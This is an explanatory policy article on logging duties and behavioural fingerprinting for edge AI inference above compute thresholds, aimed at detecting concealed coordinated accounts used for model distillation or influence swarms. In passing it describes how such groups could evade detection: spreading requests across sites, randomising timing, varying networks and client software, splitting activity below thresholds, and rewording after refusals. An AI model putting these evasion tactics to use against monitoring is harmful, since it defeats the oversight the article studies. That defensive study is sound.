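# Logging and behavioural fingerprinting for edge AI inference above a compute threshold: how coordinated traffic could be told from legitimate traffic

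## Edge inference and the case for monitoring it

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training is the earlier and usually much longer computation that produces the model. Edge inference is inference on a machine near the user, such as a phone, a server in an office or a computer at a telecom company's local site.

Several policy researchers argue that government oversight of AI should extend from training to inference. Governments could, for example, impose a logging duty on anyone who runs AI models on more than a set amount of computing power, the compute threshold. These operators would keep a minimum record of each request, and analysts would search the records for accounts or machines that a single party secretly directs. Some large AI companies already do parts of this voluntarily. No known law imposes the whole scheme on edge inference, so a description of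 it has to draw on existing rules, company practice and research proposals.

### Where the edge is, and who could keep a log there

The term "edge" is used loosely. *Sharpening the Edge II* (2022), a white paper from LF Edge, an open-source group within the Linux Foundation, usefully divides the edge at the "last mile", the network link between a service provider and its customers. The customers' side includes personal devices, such as phones and PCs, and servers that an organisation keeps in its own secure rooms. The provider's side consists of shared servers at telecom and network exchange sites. Users and enterprises typically own and run the machines on their side, while service providers own and run the shared servers.

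Who could keep a log depends mostly on where the model runs. At a provider's local site, the provider can keep one, and it has a commercial reason to because it has to bill for usage. On a personal device, only the owner or the software maker can record anything, and if the model runs offline, no one else has a record of its use.

The organisation's own server is the less obvious case. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) describes a small prototype of one, intended for uses such as a campus helpdesk or a factory-floor assistant. A single desktop PC with an 8-gigabyte graphics card runs three small language models behind a gateway, the program that receives every query. The gateway answers easy queries with one local model, compares answers from several for moderately difficult ones, and passes hard or risky ones to a 70-billion-parameter model in the cloud. In tests, the cloud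 model handled roughly a quarter of the queries, so the cloud company's log would cover only that share, while a log at the gateway would cover all of them. In a real deployment, the queries sent to the cloud might well arrive under one account, however many people had typed them.

Two roles in this set-up need separate names. An operator controls the hardware on which inference runs, and an account holder sends requests to an operator's service. The campus is an operator when it serves its own staff and students, and an account holder when it uses the cloud company's service. A logging duty on operators would therefore apply to the campus only in the first role. In the second, the campus would appear in the cloud company's logs. The developer that trained the model may be a separate party.

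A log can hold two kinds of information, content and usage metadata. Content is the text, images or other data that go into the model and come out of it. Usage metadata is everything else about a request, including its time, the account, the model, the network address and the number of tokens, which are the units of text a language model reads and writes and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For example, a record that an account sent 900 tokens to a certain model at 14:02 is metadata, while the question about a medical symptom contained in those tokens is content. Proposals for minimum logs rely on metadata because it is compact and less revealing, though it can still cause harm.

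### Why oversight would reach inference at all

Most compute rules are based on the compute used in training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a US executive order that is no longer in force and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that all three took this approach and none imposed a duty on inference. The approach made sense while the size of the training run was the best available guide to what a model could do. Two developments have since made it a weaker guide.

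One is that a finished model can do more when it spends more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning at greater length or by producing many attempts and keeping the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

$$\text{effective scale} = \text{training scale} + 0.7 \times \text{inference scale-up}$$

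A model trained with $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps by which the rules count compute, is at a tenth of the European threshold of $10^{25}$. If its operator spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds to 27. On paper, the model would then perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ operations, 100 times the threshold.

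Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. The gain is largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and in 2025 many techniques still reached a plateau beyond which extra compute brought no improvement. But laboratories were quickly extending the point at which gains stopped, and the argument depends only on some models below the threshold being able to act like models above it, not on the exact coefficient.

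The other development is towards less compute. Ansari points to compression, which fits abilities that once required a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. The desktop PC in the SWARM-LLM prototype is a modest example, though its designers added the cloud model because small models fail on hard questions.

Heavy inference is expensive, and Ord concludes that this makes freely downloadable models less attractive to users and less dangerous, because whoever runs one has to pay for the computing. Compression makes the same models cheaper to run and harder to supervise. On phones and laptops, only compression matters. Both trends matter at a provider's local sites, because inference, unlike training, spreads easily over many locations.

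*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sketches a rule for inference. Cloud companies would watch for customers whose inference compute on a model exceeds the compute used to train it by a set amount, and would report this use to a regulator unless they had authorisation or the customer was a trusted party. Caputo concedes that this is more intrusive than counting training runs, because somebody has to learn what the compute is for, and that it may fail technically if dangerous uses turn out not to need unusual amounts of compute. The rule also relies on closed models running in the cloud, where a few large companies can see them, and this becomes less true as inference moves towards the edge.

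Ord argues that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects and not their uses, whereas a threshold that includes inference would depend on how somebody uses the model. That dependence would reduce privacy and legal clarity. It is also the strongest reason for keeping logs, because a regulator who cares about use has little evidence to work with if there is no record of it.

### Harms that show up only in the aggregate

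The argument from capability explains why oversight might extend to inference, but the case for looking for coordination in particular rests on two harms. The first is a faked public consensus. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one adversary could create one by running thousands of AI personas that pose as independent citizens. The second is mass copying of a model's abilities through false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival laboratories used about 24,000 such accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

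In the copying case, a reviewer who reads one request at a time will probably miss the pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write that, so it becomes evidence only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A log that links requests to accounts and times can reveal this pattern, which no filter that examines single requests can detect.

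Inference monitoring is less well suited to detecting covert influence. Schroeder and colleagues want regulators and platforms to require detectors that scan live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, but they mean traffic on social media, where the posts appear. An operator of AI models sees the text when it is produced but generally does not see where it goes. Applying the proposal to inference logs is therefore an extrapolation, and the argument for it is weaker than in the copying case, where the requests to the model are themselves the offence.

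### Coordinated and legitimate are not opposites

Coordinated traffic means requests from many accounts or machines that follow a single plan or controller. Much of it is lawful and routine. A company that rolls out the same assistant to 5,000 employees produces thousands of accounts with identical software, similar prompts and a shared surge in use at nine in the morning. A campus helpdesk produces a similar pattern whenever an assignment is due.

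Knowing what the traffic is used for also doesn't establish whether it is legitimate. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique, and Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely apply it to their own models. Political use is also ambiguous. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies African information networks, uses "swarm" only for AI agents that maintain identities or roles, adapt to feedback and pursue a common objective of influence. It states that a large volume of AI-generated political content is not necessarily a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues admit that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and are hard to tell from manufactured ones.

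The target is therefore limited to concealed coordination, meaning coordinated traffic that somebody presents as if its sources were independent. The employer with 5,000 accounts conceals nothing if the accounts carry its name and it pays one bill. A copying operation that registers 5,000 accounts under invented names is concealing its coordination, even if its requests are individually indistinguishable from the employer's. Traffic patterns can show that accounts probably belong together, but concealment depends on how the accounts are presented, so it takes other evidence to establish whether anyone hid the connection and whether there was an innocent reason to hide it.

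### From threshold to response

Suppose a provider serves 10 million accounts from 100 edge sites, each handling 20 requests per second. It handles 2,000 requests per second in total, or 172.8 million a day, which is about 17 per account. Suppose also that one party secretly controls 1,000 of the accounts, uses each at the average rate and spreads the requests evenly across the sites. Together, these accounts send about 17,300 requests a day, or one in every 10,000. Each site receives only about 173 of them among 1.7 million others, so someone watching a single site would not notice them.

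To find such a group and act on it, the provider and its regulator would have to get through seven steps.

1. A threshold settles whether the provider has any duty. Much depends on whether the regulator counts the 100 sites one by one or as a single system.
2. Each site writes a record of every request, with at least the time, the account, the model and the token counts.
3. Somebody outside the company needs proof that the record is true, because the provider writes its own log and could leave things out.
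4. Analysts derive a behavioural fingerprint for each client: a set of measured traits, such as the rhythm and length of its requests, by which they can recognise it under another name.
5. A group test compares accounts with one another and asks whether they resemble each other more than independent users would.
6. A person or panel judges whether the group is an employer, a university, a protest movement or a concealed operation.
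7. The provider responds, perhaps with a question to the account holders, perhaps with a slower service, a suspension or a report to the authorities.

Errors at one step in this chain affect the later steps. If a site drops a tenth of its records, the fingerprints and group tests will also lack those records, and the panel at step six cannot detect the loss.

The steps are at very different stages of development. For the first, training thresholds exist in law, but an inference threshold is still only a proposal, like the one Caputo sketches. Record-keeping is much further along. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that the major providers already count tokens per request, tie requests to authenticated accounts and track the region that serves them. Proof is less developed than record-keeping. Ansari expects ordinary inference services to adopt trusted execution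 environments, which are hardware-isolated areas that can prove to outsiders which code they run, in two or three years, and cryptographic proofs of each computation in five to ten.

Fingerprints and group tests are in use, at least against copying, and Anthropic has built systems for both. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, reports that the company found and broke up a campaign whose first traces dated from early July. In a joint advisory on copying by Chinese AI firms, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that AI firms, cloud platforms and resellers correlate what they see across companies, though the recommendation is not legally binding.

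Companies still largely judge suspected copying themselves, each under its own terms of service. Their responses range from banning accounts to changing what the model returns to a suspected copier. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the company's newest methods cut the data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure does not measure how many honest customers the same methods affected.

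Nearly all of this experience comes from large central services. Ansari's ratings are based on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and a rating of "currently deployable" means only that a commercial basis for the mechanism is in production somewhere. It does not guarantee that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand a dishonest operator. Even the regional records document only where a request entered the network and where the provider routed it, not which physical machine did the work, and that gap matters at the edge. The invented provider could copy the big companies' logging software and still have to vouch for 100 sites.

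## Setting the compute threshold

The provider with 100 edge sites has to find out whether the duty applies to it before it logs anything. That depends on what the regulator measures, the figure at which the duty starts, and which machines or customers the regulator counts together. So far, lawmakers have made these choices only for training and, since November 2026, for some remote access to AI chips.

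### What a threshold could count

The simplest quantity is installed capacity, the combined peak speed of all the AI chips an operator has. The operator knows it from its inventory, and an inspector can check it against purchase records or by visiting the site. It also changes slowly, so an operator is unlikely to cross the threshold from one week to the next. But capacity doesn't measure use, and the same rack of chips could be answering a hospital's questions, rendering a film or standing idle. It is also a poor measure for personal devices, because a million phones may run the same model without any one operator controlling them.

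A regulator could instead count the compute that a single customer rents. A cloud company can get this figure from the contract when the customer reserves whole chips. The amount is much harder to measure when thousands of customers send requests to one hosted model, because they share the same chips. Each provider also knows only what it rents out, and this measure leaves out anyone who owns their hardware.

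Compute used over a period, such as a month, better matches Ord and Caputo's focus on how heavily somebody runs a model. The operator can estimate it from the hours its chips ran and how busy they were, but an outsider would have to trust those figures. An operator would also have to meter its use before it could know whether the law required it to keep records, so even a small office server would need a meter to prove that it was exempt.

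Tokens served are easier to count, and commercial providers already count them for billing, but the compute needed per token varies between models. A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token it processes. A token from a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes almost nine times as much compute as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and a model on a laptop has no billing meter.

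The remaining candidate is the compute used to train the model. The developer knows this figure, and an operator can often look it up or estimate it without measuring any use. Existing law also uses this figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above $10^{26}$. The US order also set a threshold for installed capacity, at $10^{20}$ operations per second, but only for AI training clusters within a single data centre.

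Training compute misses small models, however many people use them. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was roughly

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about a fourteenth of the European threshold. An operator could serve this model to a million accounts and the figure would not change.

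### The US rule on remote access to chips

The closest example in force of a threshold that could affect inference is an export control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, and took effect on November 19, 2026.

The rule narrows a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced AI chips in a third country, even though they needed a US licence to obtain the same chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau concluded that export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. The Bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

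Under the new rule, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another client alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several "linked data centers".

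The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts supplying compute above the threshold to these companies, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case and expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

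Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, are exempt because, according to the Bureau, they do not pose the same threat to national security. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the compute is for. This requirement excludes companies based in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

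TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length}$$

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it.

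The Bureau has set very different figures for other purposes. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it never enforced and has now rescinded, would have controlled chip exports worldwide. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, that rule treated shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, about 1,700 H100s, as a low amount of compute without significant security risks. A summary on JD Supra says that exporters had to notify the Bureau in advance of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s. It is not surprising that the new figure is stricter, since it applies to access by companies from embargoed countries rather than to chips shipped. Still, the spread suggests that the figures depend a good deal on policy judgement.

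### Whether the rule covers inference sold as a service

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s abroad and runs its own model on them is plainly within the rule. The Bureau says it wants to limit computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, so inference is not exempt as such. It is less clear whether the rule covers a Chinese company that rents no chips and only sends requests to someone else's model through an API.

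The wording gives some support to a broad reading. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a company, and an inference provider arguably supplies computing power for its customers. The exemption for recommender systems suggests that the rule covers running models as well as training them, but it gives only limited support to the broad reading because a company might run its recommender on chips that it rents directly.

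The stated purpose favours a narrower reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. Renting a chip is a close substitute for importing one, but buying answers from a hosted model is not, because the customer cannot choose what the chip runs. The Bureau has also long held that no export occurs when a foreign customer uses software on a US server without downloading it. Wiley read the new rule as materially narrowing the Bureau's earlier position but not entirely overturning it.

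The text of the rule's summary and background does not settle the question. The threshold is also hard to apply to an interface customer, because TPP measures chips and the customer has none. One could convert the customer's traffic into the number of chips needed to serve it. Assuming those chips run at 30 percent of peak speed, since chips rarely sustain their peak, a customer would have to process about 1.2 trillion tokens a day on an 8-billion-parameter model to occupy 12,000,000 TPP, or about 140 billion on a 70-billion-parameter model. Few customers would come near either figure, so even the broad reading would affect only the largest buyers of inference.

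Congress may address remote access more directly than the November rule, which works through the export and transfer of the chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026. The bill would let the Bureau regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services.

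Whichever reading prevails, the rule is quite different from the scheme discussed here. A licence and an investigation of the customer's ownership establish who is getting the compute, but they provide no record of each request, and the rule is not meant to detect groups of accounts that act together.

### A campaign that needs a third of a chip

The remote-access line is meant for companies that might build or run advanced models at scale. A covert campaign can be far smaller. Suppose one party controls 10,000 accounts on an 8-billion-parameter model, and each account handles 50 messages a day of 1,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. The campaign processes 500 million tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, it needs

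$$(5 \times 10^{8}) \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) = 8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations a day. One H100 at 30 percent of its peak speed performs about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations in a day, so the whole campaign takes up roughly a third of one chip.

The estimate is rough because it leaves out some of the work a model does on long texts, and because chips often run well below 30 percent of peak when they produce text one token at a time. But the conclusion holds even with fairly large errors. At 10 percent of peak, the campaign would still fit on a single H100. With a 70-billion-parameter model at the original 30 percent, it would need about three. The party would need about 24 million accounts of the same kind to fill the 760 chips at the remote-access line.

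To catch the campaign, the threshold would have to be as low as about 4,900 TPP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, scores about 5,300. The duty would therefore apply to single workstations in homes, laboratories and small firms, very few of which would be involved in covert campaigns.

| Line or load | As stated | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters, revoked US order | $10^{20}$ operations per second | about 101,000 |
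| "Low" yearly amount per recipient, rescinded 2025 rule | 26,900,000 TPP | about 1,700 |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | about 760 |
| Advance notice of a shipment, rescinded 2025 rule | 3,200,000 TPP | about 200 |
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | about 5,300 TPP | about a third |
| The 10,000-account campaign | $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations per day | about a third |

Measuring a different quantity does not remove the problem. Caputo's proposed rule compares a customer's inference compute with the compute used to train the model. A campaign running on Llama 3 8B would take almost 250 years to use as much compute as the model's training did. The proposal is aimed at unusually heavy use, which influence campaigns and mass copying don't require. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three rival laboratories are less than a tenth of one day's traffic at the hypothetical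 provider.

A threshold based on a customer's own use is therefore a poor way to find coordination. A threshold works better if it applies to the operator. If 10,000 accounts send requests to a large provider, the provider's total business puts it above the threshold, and its logs include those accounts however little compute they use. The threshold then only has to identify operators that are large enough to keep useful logs.

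The arrangement fails when the people running the campaign use a freely downloadable model on their own workstation, where no provider can observe it. Lowering the threshold to workstation level would legally require a log there, but those same people would be responsible for keeping it.

### Adding up sites and owners

Suppose that a regulator adopted the figure of 12,000,000 TPP as the threshold for a logging duty on inference operators, and that each of the invented provider's 100 sites has one server with eight H100s. Each site has about 126,000 TPP, roughly 1 percent of the threshold. If the regulator counts sites separately, the provider has no logging duty, although it serves 10 million accounts. If the regulator adds the sites together, the total is about 12,640,000 TPP and the duty applies at every site. The provider could then fall below the threshold again by retiring six servers.

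The remote-access rule deals with this through its idea of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a clear case, in which the company joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart by optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster.

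It is less clear how the definition applies to edge sites. The invented provider might balance workloads by sending requests from a busy site to a neighbouring one, but keep each site's data where it is. Its sites might share only the list of accounts and the billing system. Read literally, the definition requires shared resources, balanced workloads and replicated data together, and many edge networks would have only some of these. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to assess whether those sites might count as one under the rule. They also name the method of aggregation as a key issue for public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

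A logging rule for inference should arguably add up all the compute under common ownership or control, whether or not the chips are technically linked. The definition based on links makes sense in an export control, because linked data centres can work together on one large job. But a group of 1,000 accounts can spread its requests over 100 sites even if the chips never exchange data, and a company that controls all the sites could detect the group by comparing their logs. The remote-access rule already takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a logging rule could trace operators to their ultimate parent in the same way.

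Counting by owner has a precedent in the 2025 rule, but the total a chip counts towards can change with its owner's legal status. Guidance on the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips approved under an ordinary licence would count towards the total for the country where they stood. If the company then obtained a national authorisation as a trusted user, it would get its own total in that country, and its chips would count towards that instead. Joint ventures, leased servers and sites that one company owns and another runs would raise similar questions for a logging duty, and the law would have to name one responsible party for each machine.

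Adding up compute across unrelated providers is harder still. A customer may use several services for ordinary reasons, such as price or reliability, and each provider knows only its own part. A regulator could combine the parts only if the providers could tell that they shared a customer, which depends on identity checks. Any threshold also gives people who want to avoid it a reason to split their activity into parts that fall below it. Adding up compute across sites and corporate groups reduces this problem, but it requires more information about ownership and customers, and it can't do much about activity split among parties with no visible connection.

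### Keeping the figure up to date

A fixed compute threshold lets operators below it do more as technology improves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This estimate does not carry over directly to inference, but the compression that Ansari describes similarly reduces the compute needed to run a model. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability halved every year, an operator just below the threshold could serve eight times as many users after three years, with an equally good model and no new hardware.

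TPP does not reflect some of these gains. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the chip's score is the same for both. An operator that converts a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may be able to serve up to twice as many tokens with the same chips and the same TPP, usually with a small loss of quality.

These changes seem to justify a lower threshold, but better chips seem to justify a higher one. If the invented provider replaced its H100s with the same number of B200s, its total would rise from about 12.6 million to 28.8 million TPP even if it gained no customers. Ordinary workstations will also exceed any low threshold within a few years. No single TPP figure will therefore work for long. Lowering it to keep up with efficient models will bring in more and more ordinary hardware, and raising it to spare that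 hardware will exempt operators with increasingly capable models.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's training threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. A logging rule could give its regulator the same power and require a yearly review. The regulator might also add a second test, such as the number of accounts an operator serves. An operator with 10 million accounts would then remain covered however efficient its models became, and someone with a powerful workstation and no outside users would stay exempt. The rule would no longer be purely a compute threshold, but it would fit the purpose better because coordination is a relationship between accounts.

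### The dispute over thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for starting with compute, which developers can estimate at low cost before training begins and outsiders can in principle verify. It also correlates with what models can do. They would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. Other evidence would then determine what safeguards a model needs.

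*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether compute is a good enough guide even for that. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after training can improve a model while adding little to its compute count. A hard-coded threshold may therefore direct regulators' attention to the wrong models while harmful ones fall below it. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

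Both arguments concern training, and they apply unevenly to a logging duty. Hooker's objection is very strong against using compute as a sign of coordination, since a harmful campaign may need only a third of a chip. It has less force against a threshold that only decides which operators must keep logs. That threshold has to separate companies that serve many strangers and can afford to keep records from people running models for themselves, but it doesn't have to predict danger. Installed capacity does this reasonably well for data centres, and would probably do better combined with a count of accounts.

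The case for using the threshold as a first filter also depends on a later step being able to correct its mistakes. Analysts can do this for operators above the threshold by examining their logs and discarding most of what they find as harmless. Operators below it may have no logs to examine, in which case the mistake stays hidden. A regulator can reduce the number of such operators by lowering the threshold, but this imposes record-keeping on many more people who have done nothing wrong. The burden on each of them depends on how much the record has to contain.

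## What a minimum log record would contain

To link accounts, analysts need more detail than a monthly bill provides, but much less than a transcript of every conversation. A record of about ten fields per request would fall between the two. The illustrative record here combines what large providers already measure with what a search for coordinated accounts would need.

### Ten fields

Suppose somebody sends the invented provider a 620-token question and receives a 280-token answer. The edge site that handles the request could write this record:

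| Field | Example | What analysts learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07.3 | Whether accounts act together or take turns |
| Account code | a7f3c9 | Which requests came from the same account |
| Model and version | 8-billion-parameter model, version 3.1 | Which abilities the account is using |
| Tokens in and out | 620 in, 280 out | How much text went each way |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,450 | How much hidden work the answer took |
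| Serving site | Site 41 | Whether a group spreads its requests across sites |
| Network prefix | 203.0.113.0/24 | Which network the request came from |
| Client software | Python library, version 2.1 | Whether accounts run the same program |
| Tool calls | One web search | Whether the model acted on other systems |
| Outcome | Completed | Whether the request failed or the model refused it |

The account code is a pseudonym, which the provider can produce by putting the account name and a secret key through a hash function. This turns them into a short string that outsiders can't practically reverse. All 100 sites must use the same key. Otherwise one account would have a different code at each site, and a group spread across the sites would look like several smaller ones. The provider also has to decide how long to use each key. If it changed the key every night, analysts could compare accounts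 within a day but couldn't tell that the same accounts had acted together twelve days in a row. Keeping the key for months makes this possible, but it also builds up a long history of each person's activity.

The time field requires the sites' clocks to agree. Two accounts that send requests a few seconds apart through different sites will look unrelated if one site's clock runs ten seconds slow. Rounding the times causes a similar problem. The provider receives 2,000 requests a second, so if it recorded only the minute, each recorded time would cover 120,000 requests.

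The network prefix is the first part of an internet address. The one in the example covers 256 neighbouring addresses, which is often enough to tell a data centre from a home connection without identifying a single household. The prefix can mislead, because five thousand employees may share one office address and a covert group can rent connections in thousands of homes. The client software field is even easier to falsify, because the client supplies it.

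Tool calls are requests that the model makes to other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The record holds their type and number but not what the model searched for, which would be content. The outcome field is harder to keep separate from content. A server can log an error without reading the response, but a refusal often looks like any other answer, so the provider may need a program that reads the text to classify it. Refusals are probably worth this extra step, because several accounts that meet the same refusal within minutes and then reword their requests may be testing a limit together.

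It isn't always clear what counts as one request. A gateway like the one in the SWARM-LLM prototype can send one question to several models, which produces several records. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, may call a model hundreds of times after a single instruction. A shared request number would let analysts group these records and avoid mistaking one busy user for many.

The record leaves out the prompt and any hash of it. An exact hash would show that 300 accounts had sent the same text, but changing one word would change the hash, and the copying campaigns that Anthropic described used similar prompts rather than identical ones. Other hashes can match similar texts, but they reveal more about the content, and a record that included them would no longer be metadata in any useful sense.

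### What providers already record

Large providers already produce most of these fields. According to Ansari, who worked from four companies' documentation as it stood on May 22, 2026, Anthropic returns the number of input, output and reasoning tokens with each response. It also returns the number of tokens that the system wrote to or read from a cache, a temporary store of text that the model has already processed. OpenAI and Google return similar figures. Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, passes on those companies' counts and adds its own billing data.

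Location records are much coarser. Anthropic's setting for where inference runs has two values, "us" and "global". Google can log requests to other companies' models only if the customer chooses a server address tied to one region, and OpenAI has no equivalent monitoring on its standard platform. An operator with 100 edge sites would have to add its own site field.

Ansari rates six monitoring mechanisms, and the four that cover token counts, reasoning and cache counts, location, and account identity are "currently deployable". The other two fall outside the ten fields. The first would log which parts of a model each request activates. Large models often consist of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which work on any given token, and the pattern could show whether a customer is mostly writing code or looking up facts. Because the pattern depends on the text, it would also reveal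 something about content. Ansari considers this logging feasible within two or three years, although none of the four companies offers it. Ansari rates the second, measuring the energy each request uses, as "speculative". Data centres have power meters, but no provider in the sample reports energy per request.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed only seven of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's full list, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

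Retention periods vary more than the fields do. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs or arrange for OpenAI to retain nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models, including some Anthropic models that it hosts. Billing records may well last longer, but they don't necessarily describe individual requests.

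Thirty days of records is short for finding a patient group. An investigator who started in September with only 30 days of records would have missed the first traces of the copying campaign against OpenAI, which date from early July.

It also matters who holds the log. Google writes its detailed request logs for other companies' models to a database table that the customer owns. This suits a bank auditing its own staff, but it's of little use to a regulator looking for concealed coordination, because the customer may be the one under investigation.

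### Four tiers of record-keeping

In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for AI agents. It outlined versions of each measure that varied in how informative and intrusive they were, and considered what hardware and software companies could do when no single company hosts the agents. A logging duty for inference involves the same trade-off between information and intrusion, and a regulator could divide the duty into four tiers. The figures below are for the invented provider, which handles 172.8 million requests a day.

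| Tier | What the provider keeps | Added per day | Added over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily totals | One 100-byte line per account | 1 GB | 180 GB |
| Per-request metadata | One 500-byte record per request | 86 GB | 15.6 TB |
| Content after a flag | 4 KB per request from 1,000 flagged accounts | 69 MB | 12 GB |
| Content always | 4 KB for every request | 691 GB | 124 TB |

Daily totals are enough for billing and for checking whether an operator or customer has crossed a usage threshold, as in the rule Caputo sketches. They are almost useless for detecting the 1,000 secretly controlled accounts, because each one sends requests at the average rate and its total doesn't stand out.

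Detecting coordination requires metadata for each request. With it, analysts can see, without reading any prompts, whether accounts start within the same few minutes, never overlap, or move from one site to the next in the same order.

Metadata alone will rarely show what a group of accounts is doing, which is a reason to keep content after a flag. Once a test has linked 1,000 accounts, the provider can start saving their prompts and check whether they are variations on one request for training data or essay drafts from 1,000 students. This takes very little extra storage. But by then the provider will have deleted the prompts that made up the suspicious pattern, and a group that notices the investigation can stop.

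The provider could get round this by holding everyone's content for a week and deleting it unless somebody flags the account. This buffer would contain about 4.8 TB at any time. OpenAI's 30-day logs work in a broadly similar way. But a leak or a court order could expose everything in the buffer.

Keeping content permanently would reveal some groups that metadata would not. A careful operator might randomise the timing, use a separate network for each account and vary the client software, yet still send closely related prompts. Searching all stored text could link those accounts. This might justify the fourth tier for a narrow set of dangerous uses, but a general duty would mean storing the conversations of 10 million account holders to find a thousand.

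### The cost of storage

The sum for the second tier is short:

$$172.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ requests} \times 500 \text{ bytes} = 86.4 \text{ GB a day}$$

Over 180 days this comes to about 15.6 TB. The allowance of 500 bytes is reasonable. In *A Budget-Based Frugal Observability Governor for Decentralized Edge Agents*, Zhang measured about 230 bytes per entry in a plain log of sensor readings and about 416 in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format that adds long identification numbers and precise timestamps. The remaining space could hold a request number and the codes outsiders would need to check whether anyone had altered the record.

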